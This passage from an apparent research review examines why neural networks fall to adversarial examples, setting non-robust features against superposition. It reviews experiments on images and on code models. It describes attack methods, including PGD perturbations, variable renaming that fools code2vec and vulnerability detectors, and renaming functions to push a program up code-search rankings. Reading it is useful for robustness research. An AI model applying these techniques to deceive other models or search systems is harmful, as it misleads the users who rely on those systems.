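Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an input into one number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. It is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \ge \rho.$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if it still agrees after the attacker has made the worst permitted change to every input:

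$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some $\rho$ clearly above zero, but doesn't meet the second for any $\gamma \ge 0$.

Suppose a feature is always +1 or −1 on ordinary pictures and matches the label on 95% of them. Its average agreement with the label is $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.9$. If an attacker can shift its value by at most 0.3, the average stays at 0.6 or above, so the feature is robust. Another feature matches the label on 80% of pictures, for an average of 0.6, but the attacker can shift it by 2. Its average under attack is −1.4, so on average it points to the wrong class.

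Ordinary training treats robust and non-robust features alike because its loss depends only on how useful a feature is. Adversarial training computes the loss on attacked inputs, which penalizes reliance on non-robust features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) reports that adversarial training made toy networks discard exactly the features designed to be non-robust.

The most accurate classifier can also be fragile. Ilyas and colleagues show this for classes that form two bell-shaped clouds. If the coordinates vary independently, the best classifier gives each one a weight of $\mu_i / \sigma_i^2$, its class mean divided by its variance. If the first coordinate averages ±1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the second averages ±0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the weights are 1 and 40. This classifier is right 98.7% of the time, compared with 84% for one that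 uses only the first coordinate. But an L2 change of 0.2 can lower its accuracy to 9%, while the simpler classifier still gets 79% right.

In Tanay and Griffin's account, the boundary tilts toward directions in which the data hardly vary and which carry almost no information, whereas the narrow direction in this example carries the best evidence. Adversarial training recovers the true means but overestimates the noise in narrow directions, which lowers their weight.

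### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

The main evidence comes from an experiment in which every training picture seems to have the wrong label. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. They chose a target class for each training picture, then used 100 steps of PGD to alter the picture so that the network would assign it to that class. The L2 limit on each alteration was 0.5, or about 2.3 brightness levels per value if spread evenly. They labelled each altered picture with its target class, trained a new network on these pictures alone, and tested it on unaltered pictures with their original labels.

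They chose the target class either at random or by always taking the next class in the list, which gave every cat the label "deer" and every dog the label "frog". They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some ImageNet photographs into nine broad groups such as dogs and insects. The table gives the percentage of ordinary test pictures that the new networks classified correctly.

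| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, right labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Someone who learned the classes from these pictures would do very badly. With random labels, the visible shapes predict nothing, so a network that relied on them would score about 10% on CIFAR-10, the same as guessing. With the next-class labels, the shapes consistently predict the wrong class, so the network would label an ordinary cat "deer" and score close to zero.

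A control experiment produced that outcome. The researchers altered the pictures using an adversarially trained network, whose features barely respond to small changes. A new network trained on these pictures classified only 5.8% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and assigned 65.5% to the next class in the list. When the perturbations came from the ordinary network, the new network classified 43.7% correctly and assigned 16.2% to the next class.

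The result rules out the idea that these perturbations are only quirks of the network under attack. If the pattern that made the first network classify a cat as a deer had nothing to do with real deer, learning it wouldn't help a new network recognize them. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) describes two possible worlds. In the first, adversarial examples exploit faults that better training would fix. In the second, they reverse evidence that classifiers need to be accurate. The experiment could succeed only in the second world.

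Overfitting to the training pictures can't be the whole explanation either, because the test pictures were new to both networks. They also got 55% (random labels) and 44% (next-class labels) right on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later.

### Training on pictures without the fragile evidence

If non-robust features make a network fragile, then removing them from the training pictures should make ordinary training safer. Ilyas and colleagues couldn't remove them directly, so they used an adversarially trained network as a filter. For each training picture $x$, they started from another picture chosen at random and changed it until the filter network represented it in nearly the same way:

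$$\min_{x_r} \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2,$$

where $g$ gives the numbers in the network's last layer before the output. They kept the label of $x$. Anything that the filter network ignores comes from the random starting picture and should say nothing about the label. As a comparison, they built a second set in the same way with an ordinary network as the filter.

The next table gives accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test pictures, without an attack and under two L2 budgets.

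| Training | No attack | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, on the set from the ordinary filter | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, on the set from the robust filter | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |

Changing only the training pictures raised accuracy under the smaller attack from 4% to 48%. This is good evidence that the data contribute to the weakness, but weaker evidence that non-robust features are the whole cause, because the network remained far more fragile than the one used as the filter. Both attacks were also small, with budgets of about 1 and 2 brightness levels per value.

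### The debate in *Distill*

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several responses to these experiments, with replies from Ilyas and his colleagues. Goh and Wallace offered other reasons why a network might learn from the relabelled pictures.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that the perturbations might contain small amounts of robust features. For example, suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by 0.1. If the labels are random, the feature is initially unrelated to them, so even a shift of 0.1 towards the target class creates a real correlation that a network can learn. This can't happen with the next-class labels, because a cat relabelled as a dog still has a value of 0.9, which indicates a cat.

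To measure the leak, Goh trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. It scored 23.5% when trained with random labels. With next-class labels it scored 6.81%, below the 10% expected from guessing. He compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which matches the Restricted ImageNet result, but his test used CIFAR-10, where the total was 63.3%. The leak is therefore a larger share of the result than he suggests, and 23.5% is only a lower bound. The next-class experiment is much better evidence for non-robust features, even though its accuracy is lower. The authors replied that they had designed it for this reason.

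Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar result without any perturbations. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and used it to label the CIFAR-10 training pictures. He then trained a new network on only the 18,768 pictures that the first had labelled wrongly, keeping the wrong labels. The new network classified 49.7% of the test pictures correctly. In another test, a digit classifier labelled pictures of clothing as digits, and a network trained on those pictures and labels read handwritten digits with 91% accuracy.

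Wallace concluded that the labels leak knowledge from the old network to the new one, which is called distillation. Engstrom and colleagues agreed with this description but rejected Wallace's objection. A network that associates green backgrounds with frogs may label a horse in a field "frog", and a new network can learn the same association from that mistake. The experiments also worked between networks of different designs, so the new network couldn't have copied the old one's weights. It could only have learned features, and those features had to be useful for it to do well on real pictures.

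Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made adversarial examples that teach a new network nothing useful. PGD lowers the loss for the target class, so it may well add real evidence for that class, such as a bluer background when the target is "plane". Nakkiran trained ten more networks $f_i$ and searched for changes that fooled the network under attack, $f$, while the other ten kept giving the right answer:

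$$\min_{\delta} \; L(f, x + \delta, y_{targ}) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i, x + \delta, y)\big].$$

The table compares the two attacks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The last two columns describe a new network trained on the altered pictures with next-class labels.

| Attack | Fools its target | Transfers to a new network | New network gives the right class | New network gives the next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
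| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fool the target network almost every time, but they don't transfer to other networks and contain nothing that helps a new network recognize real pictures. His attack needs ten extra networks to avoid shared features, so the result doesn't show how common such examples are among those that ordinary attacks find. But it does prove that a network can have many errors of this kind close to its training pictures.

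He also built a problem in which a network becomes fragile without any non-robust evidence in the data. Each picture is almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. After one pass through the training data, the network was robust. Once it had learned to reproduce almost all the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1 could flip nearly every test answer.

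Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing faults in a model won't remove those. They also used Nakkiran's result to support their explanation of transfer. In the original study, network designs that learned more from the relabelled pictures were also easier to fool with adversarial examples made for another network. If two networks share a feature, a perturbation that reverses it should fool both, while one that exploits a fault in only one of them shouldn't transfer.

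However, whether networks prefer non-robust to robust features when the two conflict depends on the experimental setup. In the original next-class experiment, the network followed the non-robust features more often, giving the right answer 43.7% of the time and the next class 16.2% of the time. In Nakkiran's repeat with PGD, the network followed the visible shapes more often, 40.4% of the time compared with 23.7% for the non-robust features.

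The definition drew criticism too. Nakkiran called it vacuous because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the real data. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, described how to make such a counterpart by adding a useless, fragile feature to a useful, robust one. Engstrom and colleagues conceded the point but noted that an attack on this mixture would flip only its useless part. A network trained on the altered pictures would learn to associate the shapes with the wrong labels and fail. Since their networks succeeded, the experiment supports a stronger claim than the definition expresses.

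### Retests from 2021 to 2026

The relabelling result has held up. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with both random and next-class labels and again found that networks can learn from non-robust features alone. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extended it to five medical and biological image datasets. That study assigned target classes at random and attributes any accuracy above chance to non-robust features alone. Goh's measurements suggest that this inference is too strong, because robust features can also contribute to accuracy when targets are random.

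The experiment with filtered pictures has fared worse. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports that, at a budget of 8/255, adversarial training gives a robust accuracy of 61.6% and ordinary training on the filtered pictures gives only 2.0%. A change of 8/255 to every value has an L2 size of 1.74, about three and a half times the largest budget that Ilyas and colleagues used. The filtering therefore gives some protection against very small changes but almost none at the usual test budget.

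Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features are also useful to networks that learn without labels. They built one set of pictures with a robust filter and one with an ordinary filter, then trained networks on them in several ways. These included contrastive learning, which teaches a network to recognize that two altered copies come from the same picture, and diffusion, which teaches it to remove noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's representation and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained from natural pictures.

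On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.65 with ordinary labelled training, but 0.07 with contrastive learning and 0.14 with a diffusion model. For robust features, it was between 0.78 and 0.88 for all three. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone plants in training pictures to trigger a chosen label.

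The comparison with a planted mark goes too far, because non-robust features help a network classify untouched pictures and a planted mark doesn't. A network that removes noise also gains little by preserving a faint pattern, even one that predicts the label well. Still, the result limits the sense in which these features are "real", since they predict the labels but don't seem to capture much else about the pictures.

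Non-robust features may also be less alien than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that they rely on the same underlying patterns as robust features. If so, a perturbation that looks like noise could still work by changing a network's response to something like fur.

### In code, the feature is often a name

Non-robust features are hard to point out in a photograph, but in a program they are often identifiers, such as variable names. Yefet and colleagues measured how much code2vec depends on variable names. They tested it only on methods it had named correctly, so its initial F1 was 100. When they replaced every variable name with an "unknown" marker at test time, F1 fell to 79.98. A new model trained without variable names reached 90.40.

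The first drop probably overstates how much information the names contain, because the original model was never trained without them. Retraining recovers about half of the loss, so the original model was using names for answers it could have got from the rest of the method.

The remaining gap of 9.6 points may also be slightly too large, since any new model will miss some methods that the original happened to get right. That effect seems small, because a model retrained with names but with a vocabulary of only 100,000 scored 98.99. Variable names therefore fit the definition of a useful, non-robust feature well, because they help on ordinary code and an attacker can change them at will.

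The retrained model has no access to variable names, but its input still contains other words, such as the names of the methods that the code calls. A score of 90.40 therefore doesn't mean that the model works out what a method does.

An attacker can also exploit names without using the model at all. Yefet and colleagues gave each variable name $v$ a score for each method name $y$:

$$\text{score}(v, y) = \frac{\#(y, v)}{\#(v)},$$

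the share of the variable name's occurrences in the training data that fall in methods called $y$. If a variable name occurs 50 times, 40 of them in methods called `run`, its score for `run` is 0.8. Renaming a variable to one of the top-scoring names is the counting method that beat DAMP for four of ten target names. For `run`, the success rates were 59% with counting and 48% with DAMP. For the other three, `mergeFrom`, `size` and `value`, the gap was five points or less.

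For these four targets, simple counts of the training data were enough to find names that fool the model, as one would expect if it had learned real associations between names. But names chosen this way did much worse on some other targets. They made the model predict `isEmpty` in only 2% of cases, compared with 21% for DAMP. In untargeted attacks they changed 46% of correct answers, fewer than random names did. Many of code2vec's errors must therefore come from something other than these associations.

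The score can also be high by coincidence. A name that occurs only once in the training data, in a method called `run`, gets the highest possible score of 1. Such an association may predict nothing about new code, and a model that has memorized it has overfitted.

In one of the paper's examples, adding the line `int introsorter = 0;` to a method that reverses an array, or to one that looks up an index, makes code2vec label the method `sort` with a probability of 100%. Introsort is a sorting algorithm, so the name is sensible evidence that a method sorts, although an unused variable should count for very little. The gibberish name `scsqbhj`, which made a graph network choose the wrong variable, has no meaning that could explain the error.

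Few of the adversarial edits worked on more than one program, and Yefet and colleagues found no significant evidence that they transfer between models trained on the same data. If shared features explain transfer between image classifiers, the lack of evidence for it here suggests that many of the code attacks exploit faults specific to one model. To test this, researchers could label adversarially renamed methods with the original model's wrong answers, train a new model on them, and check whether it names ordinary methods correctly.

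### High scores without finding the flaw

Whether a function contains a security flaw depends on what the code does, not on how it looks. In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023), Risse and Böhme tested six vulnerability detectors that had done well on benchmarks. The detectors couldn't distinguish flawed functions from their fixed versions. A fix may change only a line or two and leave the names and general style the same, so a model that relies on those cues will classify both versions the same way.

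*Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024), by Risse, Liu and Böhme, traces part of the problem to how the task is set up. Most studies give a model one function at a time, but in almost all the cases that Risse and colleagues examined, the function alone didn't contain enough information to decide whether it was safe. For example, a function that copies text without checking its length is safe only if every caller checks first. Yet a model given only word counts can score well on these benchmarks.

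That may help explain why ALERT, CODA and STRIKE succeeded so often on vulnerability detection. If a detector's correct answers depend on word choice, changing the words will often change those answers.

### A mistake of the model or of the task

Whether using a predictive feature is a mistake depends on what the model is for. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a "fundamentally human phenomenon" because people decide which changes shouldn't matter, and ordinary training doesn't give the model that information. A classifier that uses a faint but reliable pattern has done what its loss function rewards. In Nakkiran's example of black and white squares, by contrast, memorizing wrong labels damaged the network, and the resulting errors would not help under any loss.

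In vulnerability detection, the problem comes mostly from the task itself. When the input doesn't determine whether the code is vulnerable, a model can score well only by using features that happen to correlate with the label in that dataset.

Code2vec is harder to judge. The programmer who named a method usually also named its variables, so it makes sense for the model to use those names, as programmers do. But the weight it gives them is hard to defend, because one unused variable can override an entire method body.

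The training method can be at fault for a model's fragility even when the features the model uses do predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues describe a two-dimensional problem with a boundary that is both perfectly accurate and robust. Ordinary training still finds a fragile boundary, because it doesn't penalize using a second feature that also predicts the label.

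## Third explanation: networks store more features than they have dimensions

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled one network almost every time, but a new network trained on the perturbed images learned nothing about real pictures. If such errors don't come from real evidence in the data, they may come from how a network stores features. When a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, the features overlap, and an attacker can increase one feature's activation by slightly changing many others.

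### Directions that overlap

A layer that outputs 512 numbers has 512 dimensions. If each feature $i$ has its own direction $v_i$ in that space, with a length of 1, the layer's output is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength $a_i$ of its feature:

$$h = \sum_i a_i v_i.$$

To read the strength of feature $j$, the next layer multiplies $h$ by $v_j$, number by number, and adds up the results:

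$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_i \cdot v_j).$$

The sum on the right is the interference, the part of the reading that comes from other features. It disappears if all the directions are at right angles to each other, but 512 dimensions have room for only 512 such directions. A network can store more features if it uses directions that are almost at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that the number of these almost-perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

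Some networks must store more features than they have dimensions. ResNet-18, an image classifier, has to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes using 512 numbers, as Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. The directions for its classes therefore can't all be at right angles to each other.

Overlap causes little error if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. In the smallest case, two features share a single number, $h = x_1 - x_2$. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, recovers $x_1$ from $h$ and $x_2$ from $-h$ whenever only one feature is present. If both are present, with $x_1 = 0.8$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, then $h = 0.3$ and the recovered values are 0.3 and 0, which are wrong. When each feature is present in 10% of inputs, independently of the other, both are present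 in only 1%. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement antipodal because it stores the two features in opposite directions.

### Adding up the overlaps on purpose

Suppose the direction for "cat" overlaps with 100 other directions by 0.1 each. If an ordinary picture contains one of those other features at full strength, that feature adds 0.1 to the cat reading. The network can remove this error by subtracting 0.15 from every cat reading and applying a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The subtraction also lowers the reading for real cats by 0.15.

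Now let an attacker change each feature by up to 0.05. Raising the cat feature directly adds 0.05, which the subtraction removes. Raising the 100 others adds

$$100 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.5.$$

Together, the changes add 0.55, so after the subtraction the network's value for "cat" is still 0.4, even though no cat is present. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear explanation, with features in place of pixels.

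The attacker's advantage depends on how the changes are limited. In this example, each feature has its own limit, as under an L-infinity budget. An L2 budget limits the combined size of all the changes, and the best combination then raises the cat reading only $\sqrt{1 + 100 \times 0.1^2} \approx 1.4$ times as much as using the whole budget on the cat feature. The example also assumes that the attacker can adjust each feature separately. In a real network, the attacker changes pixels, and each pixel affects many features, so the most harmful combination may be impossible to produce.

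### Small networks with known features

Nobody has a complete list of a real network's features, so Elhage and colleagues built small networks whose inputs are the features themselves. Each feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list $x$ into fewer numbers, $h = Wx$, and tries to rebuild it:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b).$$

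With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on sparsity. When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon, in which neighbouring directions overlap by 0.31 and the others by −0.81. The ReLU removes the effect of the negative overlaps when only one feature is present, and a negative bias $b$ reduces the effect of the positive ones. Without the ReLU, storing more features than dimensions never helped.

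To measure superposition, Elhage and colleagues added up the squares of all the weights in $W$ and divided by the number of dimensions. A stored feature adds about 1 to the sum and a dropped one about 0, so 60 stored features in 20 dimensions give about 3 features per dimension. They attacked the networks with changes of up to 10% of the average L2 norm of the inputs. As superposition formed, vulnerability more than tripled, closely following the number of features per dimension.

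More training data wouldn't remove this weakness. For sparse features, the network with the lowest possible loss uses superposition, so an attacker can fool even a network that has learned its task as well as it can. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice, because other theories explain them without superposition. These small networks also don't classify anything, so "vulnerable" here means only that the attack makes the rebuilt list less accurate.

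### Changing superposition, then changing robustness

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended these experiments to test whether each property affects the other. Their networks had 20 hidden units to represent 100 equally important features. They trained 30 networks on data of varying sparsity, from every feature appearing in every input to each feature appearing in a tenth of the inputs.

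The attack added a little noise to avoid gradient masking, then took one gradient step with an L2 size of 10% of the average input norm. Vulnerability again rose with superposition. When Gorton and Lewis repeated Elhage and colleagues' attack, the correlation between vulnerability and superposition was about 0.99.

In one clear exception, vulnerability dropped when the features formed antipodal pairs, even though the networks stored more features than dimensions. Gorton and Lewis don't explain this. One possible reason is that each feature in such a pair overlaps with only one other, so an attacker can combine only a few small effects.

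They then trained new networks on equal parts ordinary and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, these networks had less superposition and were less vulnerable than ordinary ones, whose average overlap was about twice as large. Many of the robust networks also resisted attacks better than their number of features per dimension would predict, so the arrangement of the features must matter as well as their number.

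Varying sparsity changes superposition indirectly, and it also changes the inputs used to test each network. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make them underestimate the effect, since sparser inputs leave fewer ReLUs open to attack. The adversarially trained networks provide a check, because they have less superposition on the same data.

### Robust ResNet18 models and a disputed measure

Gorton and Lewis looked for evidence in real networks, using ResNet18 models that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with attacks of different L2 sizes. The largest size was 5, or about 3 brightness levels per value if spread evenly. They estimated superposition with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder converts a layer's output into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then approximately rebuilds the output from that list. Each entry in the list has a learned direction,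 which researchers treat as an estimate of a feature.

Gorton and Lewis allowed the autoencoders 8, 16 or 32 non-zero entries. At each setting, the autoencoders rebuilt the outputs of the more robust models more accurately. They take this as a sign of less superposition, since a layer with more overlapping features should be harder to rebuild from a few entries. They write that they have no other hypothesis for the lower error.

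An autoencoder can have a higher error on one layer than on another even when neither has superposition. For example, one layer might store 10 features and another 80, with all features in each layer at right angles, so that none overlap, and present in every input. An autoencoder with 8 entries will rebuild the first layer much better. Adversarial training could therefore lower the error by simplifying a representation, whether or not its features overlapped before. This is a reasonable alternative because Salvatore and colleagues found that robust networks have class regions of lower dimension, although they measured pictures rather than layer outputs.

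Attacks also activated more autoencoder entries. In the last stage of the network, the average rose from 126 for ordinary pictures to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under the one-step sign method. According to a September 2025 correction, a plotting error exaggerated the difference in the original graph. The remaining increase under PGD fits the idea that attacks combine many features, but an autoencoder may need extra entries for any unusual layer output.

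Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used autoencoders differently and got a different answer. They gave each entry a share $p_i$ of the total activation and calculated the number of "effective features" as

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

Four entries with equal shares give 4, while one entry with 97% and three with 1% each give 1.2. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives a measure that, in toy models, correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated from the weights.

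Adversarial training raised the number of effective features in some cases and lowered it in others. On image tasks with two classes, the number rose by up to 100%, while on those with ten classes it fell by up to 60%. Single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost features, but those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost features and the deeper ones gained many.

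These results contradict the prediction that robust training always reduces superposition. But $F$ measures how evenly activation is spread across the autoencoder's entries, not how much their directions overlap. The antipodal dip suggests that a robust network could use more features and arrange them less harmfully. Gorton and Lewis used ImageNet models, so the two sets of results differ in both data and measures.

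*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a September 2026 survey by Shi, Li and colleagues, concludes that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that it remains unresolved how common the mechanism is in deep networks. The central gap, which Gorton and Lewis acknowledge, is that they couldn't measure how much superposition contributes, because they had no way to change it directly in a real network and see whether the network's robustness changed.

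### Predicting the direction of an attack

If overlap between features causes the errors, researchers should be able to calculate the attack from the overlaps. Stevinson and colleagues first described such a test in October 2025. Each input in their artificial task contains several pieces of evidence for each class, and the right answer is the class with the largest total. This let them recalculate the right answer after every attack, which nobody can do exactly for photographs.

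A linear network squeezed the evidence into a few hidden units and then gave each class a score. If $W_e$ holds the weights that produce the hidden units and $w_j$ is the direction from which the network reads class $j$, the best L2 attack from class $j$ to class $k$ is

$$\delta \propto W_e^T (w_k - w_j).$$

A network that stores three classes in two dimensions might use the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$, writing and reading each class along the same direction. The best attack for turning class 1 into class 2 moves the hidden units by $(-1, 1)$. This lowers the evidence for class 1 by one unit, raises the evidence for class 2 by one unit and lowers the evidence for class 3 by 1.4 units, so the largest change is to a class that is neither the right answer nor the target. If the direction for class 3 were $(0.71, 0.71)$ instead, the attack would leave its evidence unchanged.

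The perturbations that PGD found matched the formula closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score about 0. This is not very surprising, because for a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, and PGD follows the gradient. As Shi and colleagues point out, the formula alone doesn't establish that superposition causes the vulnerability.

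Experiments that varied the number of classes are more informative. The table gives robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2.

| Hidden units | One class per unit | Two classes per unit | Three classes per unit | Four classes per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Accuracy falls steadily as more classes share each hidden unit. Part of the fall may come from the number of classes itself, because with more classes, the second-highest score tends to be closer to the highest. In a separate test with one hidden unit per class, Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts. A network that wide can reproduce the labelling rule exactly, leaving no errors for an attacker to find, but real classifiers have no such simple rule to reproduce.

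Another experiment kept one class direction at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change the evidence for that class, as the formula predicts.

Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of small patches, and inserted a narrow layer just before the output. For each successful attack, they measured how much the pixel changes shifted the scores of the classes not involved, and compared these shifts with the overlaps between class directions. An attack that turned a truck into a car, for example, also lowered the score for horse and raised the score for ship. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the shifts and the overlaps was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two numbers and 0.16 when it had ten.

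The same networks provide evidence that overlap in this layer is not the main cause of their errors. As the layer widened from two numbers to ten, the average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under PGD at a budget of 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Ordinary accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, so the attack overturned about 80% of correct answers in the narrowest networks and about 85% in the widest.

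Stevinson and colleagues cite the flat robust accuracy as evidence that vulnerability isn't just a loss of capacity. The flat accuracy also means that removing most of the overlap near the output gave almost no protection. Overlap in earlier layers could still matter, but this experiment didn't measure it. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, not that it is necessary. The artificial task supports the claim that it is sufficient, and the vision transformer results show that overlap can influence the form of an attack without determining how often it succeeds.

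### A rival to non-robust features, or their mechanism

The title of Gorton and Lewis's paper presents superposition as an alternative to the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues. The two accounts disagree about what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues say it depends on the data and on the changes an attacker is allowed to make. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust if its direction is at right angles to the directions that decide the class, and fragile if it overlaps with them.

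But the accounts can also be compatible. In August 2026, Elimadi proposed that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, and that the network then needs less superposition because it has fewer features to store. To test this, Elimadi used the same kind of network as Gorton and Lewis, with 100 features in 20 hidden units, and multiplied 30 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. At all four sparsity levels, from 78% to 90%, adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 scaled-down features. At the two highest levels, a network trained without it kept all 100, so scaling features down wasn't enough on its own to make a network drop them.

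The experiment's design nearly guaranteed this outcome, though. At 88% sparsity, the attack has an L2 size of about 1, five times the largest value a faint feature can take. Dropping a faint feature adds at most 0.04 to the squared error, compared with up to 36 for a strong one. The faint features also don't predict a label, because the network only rebuilds its input, so they are non-robust but not "useful" in Ilyas and colleagues' sense. Elimadi describes the design as an approximation. The experiment is better evidence that having fewer features reduces superposition than that real networks drop the same kind of feature.

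Superposition makes it harder to explain how networks learn from relabelled pictures. Suppose the directions for wheels and deer happen to overlap in a particular network. An attacker could then get the answer "deer" by adding faint traces of wheels. A new network trained on the altered pictures, labelled "deer", would learn that wheels indicate deer, which wouldn't help it recognize real deer. Accidental overlap therefore explains Nakkiran's perturbations well, but not why Ilyas and colleagues' new networks succeeded.

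Gorton and Lewis suggest that the attacks activate combinations of features that are themselves useful, which could explain the success if the overlaps reflect real similarities instead of accidents. Stevinson and colleagues found some support for this idea: vision transformers trained from different random starting points developed similar overlaps, with cat closer to dog, for example. If the overlaps do reflect real similarities, a perturbation could exploit them and still contain evidence that another network can use. Superposition would then help produce non-robust features, as well as cause errors unrelated to the data.

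### No test yet on a code model

None of these experiments attacked a code model or a language model. Bereska and colleagues measured up to 20 effective features per neuron in Pythia-70M, a small language model, but they didn't try to fool it. Stevinson and colleagues point out that the larger Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using 4,096 numbers, so its token directions must overlap.

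The same must be true of code2vec, which has roughly 350 million parameters for 200,000 possible answers, or at most 1,750 parameters per answer. The graph networks, which have only a few possible answers, were harder to fool. This fits the superposition account, but the models also differ in other ways.

Renaming a variable gives an attacker less control than changing a toy model's input directly. A new name replaces one embedding with another, which changes many features at once by fixed amounts. The attacker can't add 0.05 to each of 100 chosen features, but can search thousands of names for one whose changes add up to a large error. A gibberish name such as `scsqbhj` might work this way, or it might exploit some other fault in the model. Researchers could test whether renaming fools code models with narrower layers more often than equally accurate models with wider layers.

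## Whether image and code failures have the same cause

Shifting a pixel's brightness by a few levels and renaming a variable both leave the right answer unchanged. Researchers use the same name for the resulting errors in both cases, but the errors could have different causes.

### The case for separate causes

Yefet and colleagues point out that every change to code is perceptible. People see no difference between the original panda image and the altered one, so the classifier must have responded to something that people don't use. But people can see when a name in a program has changed, and programmers do use names.

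Renaming a function removes one clue about what it does and adds another. *Vulnerable Code Search* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on models that rank stored programs by their similarity to a search query. In one example, the query was "fastest way to load data" and the program was `write_fits`, which writes a table to a file. The attack renamed the function `load_fast` and also renamed its variables. The similarity score rose from 0.26 to 0.68 on CodeT5+, the small model used to find the names, and from 0.02 to 0.47 on Nomic-embed-code, which is about 60 times larger. A programmer looking for a fast way to load data might also open `load_fast`. The attack also found a clumsier name, `preloadfastrab`, which still contains "load" and "fast".

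A defender can also replace every variable name with the same "unknown" marker, so that renaming variables cannot change the model's answer, although the model loses some accuracy. The same method does not work for pixels, because setting them all to grey removes the picture.

Yefet and colleagues also tried replacing only the most unusual variable name, the one whose embedding was furthest from the average of the other names and constants. This defence raised the share of correct answers that code2vec kept under untargeted renaming from 6% to 74%, and lowered its F1 by about 2 points. The defence would probably work less well against an attacker who knew about it, which this one didn't. Replacing one name is similar to cutting an adversarial patch out of a picture, and the same approach can't stop an image attack spread over 150,000 pixel values.

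Misleading names also occur without an attacker. Programmers copy a method and forget to rename its variables, or choose a vague name in a hurry. Even random names often cause code2vec to make wrong predictions, so its errors seem to come partly from ordinary unreliability on unusual inputs.

These arguments apply mainly to names, and they fit some models better than others. Random characters hardly affected the graph network GGNN, but characters chosen with the gradient changed 42% of its correct answers. This gap between random and deliberate changes is much closer to what happens with pixels.

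### The case for one cause

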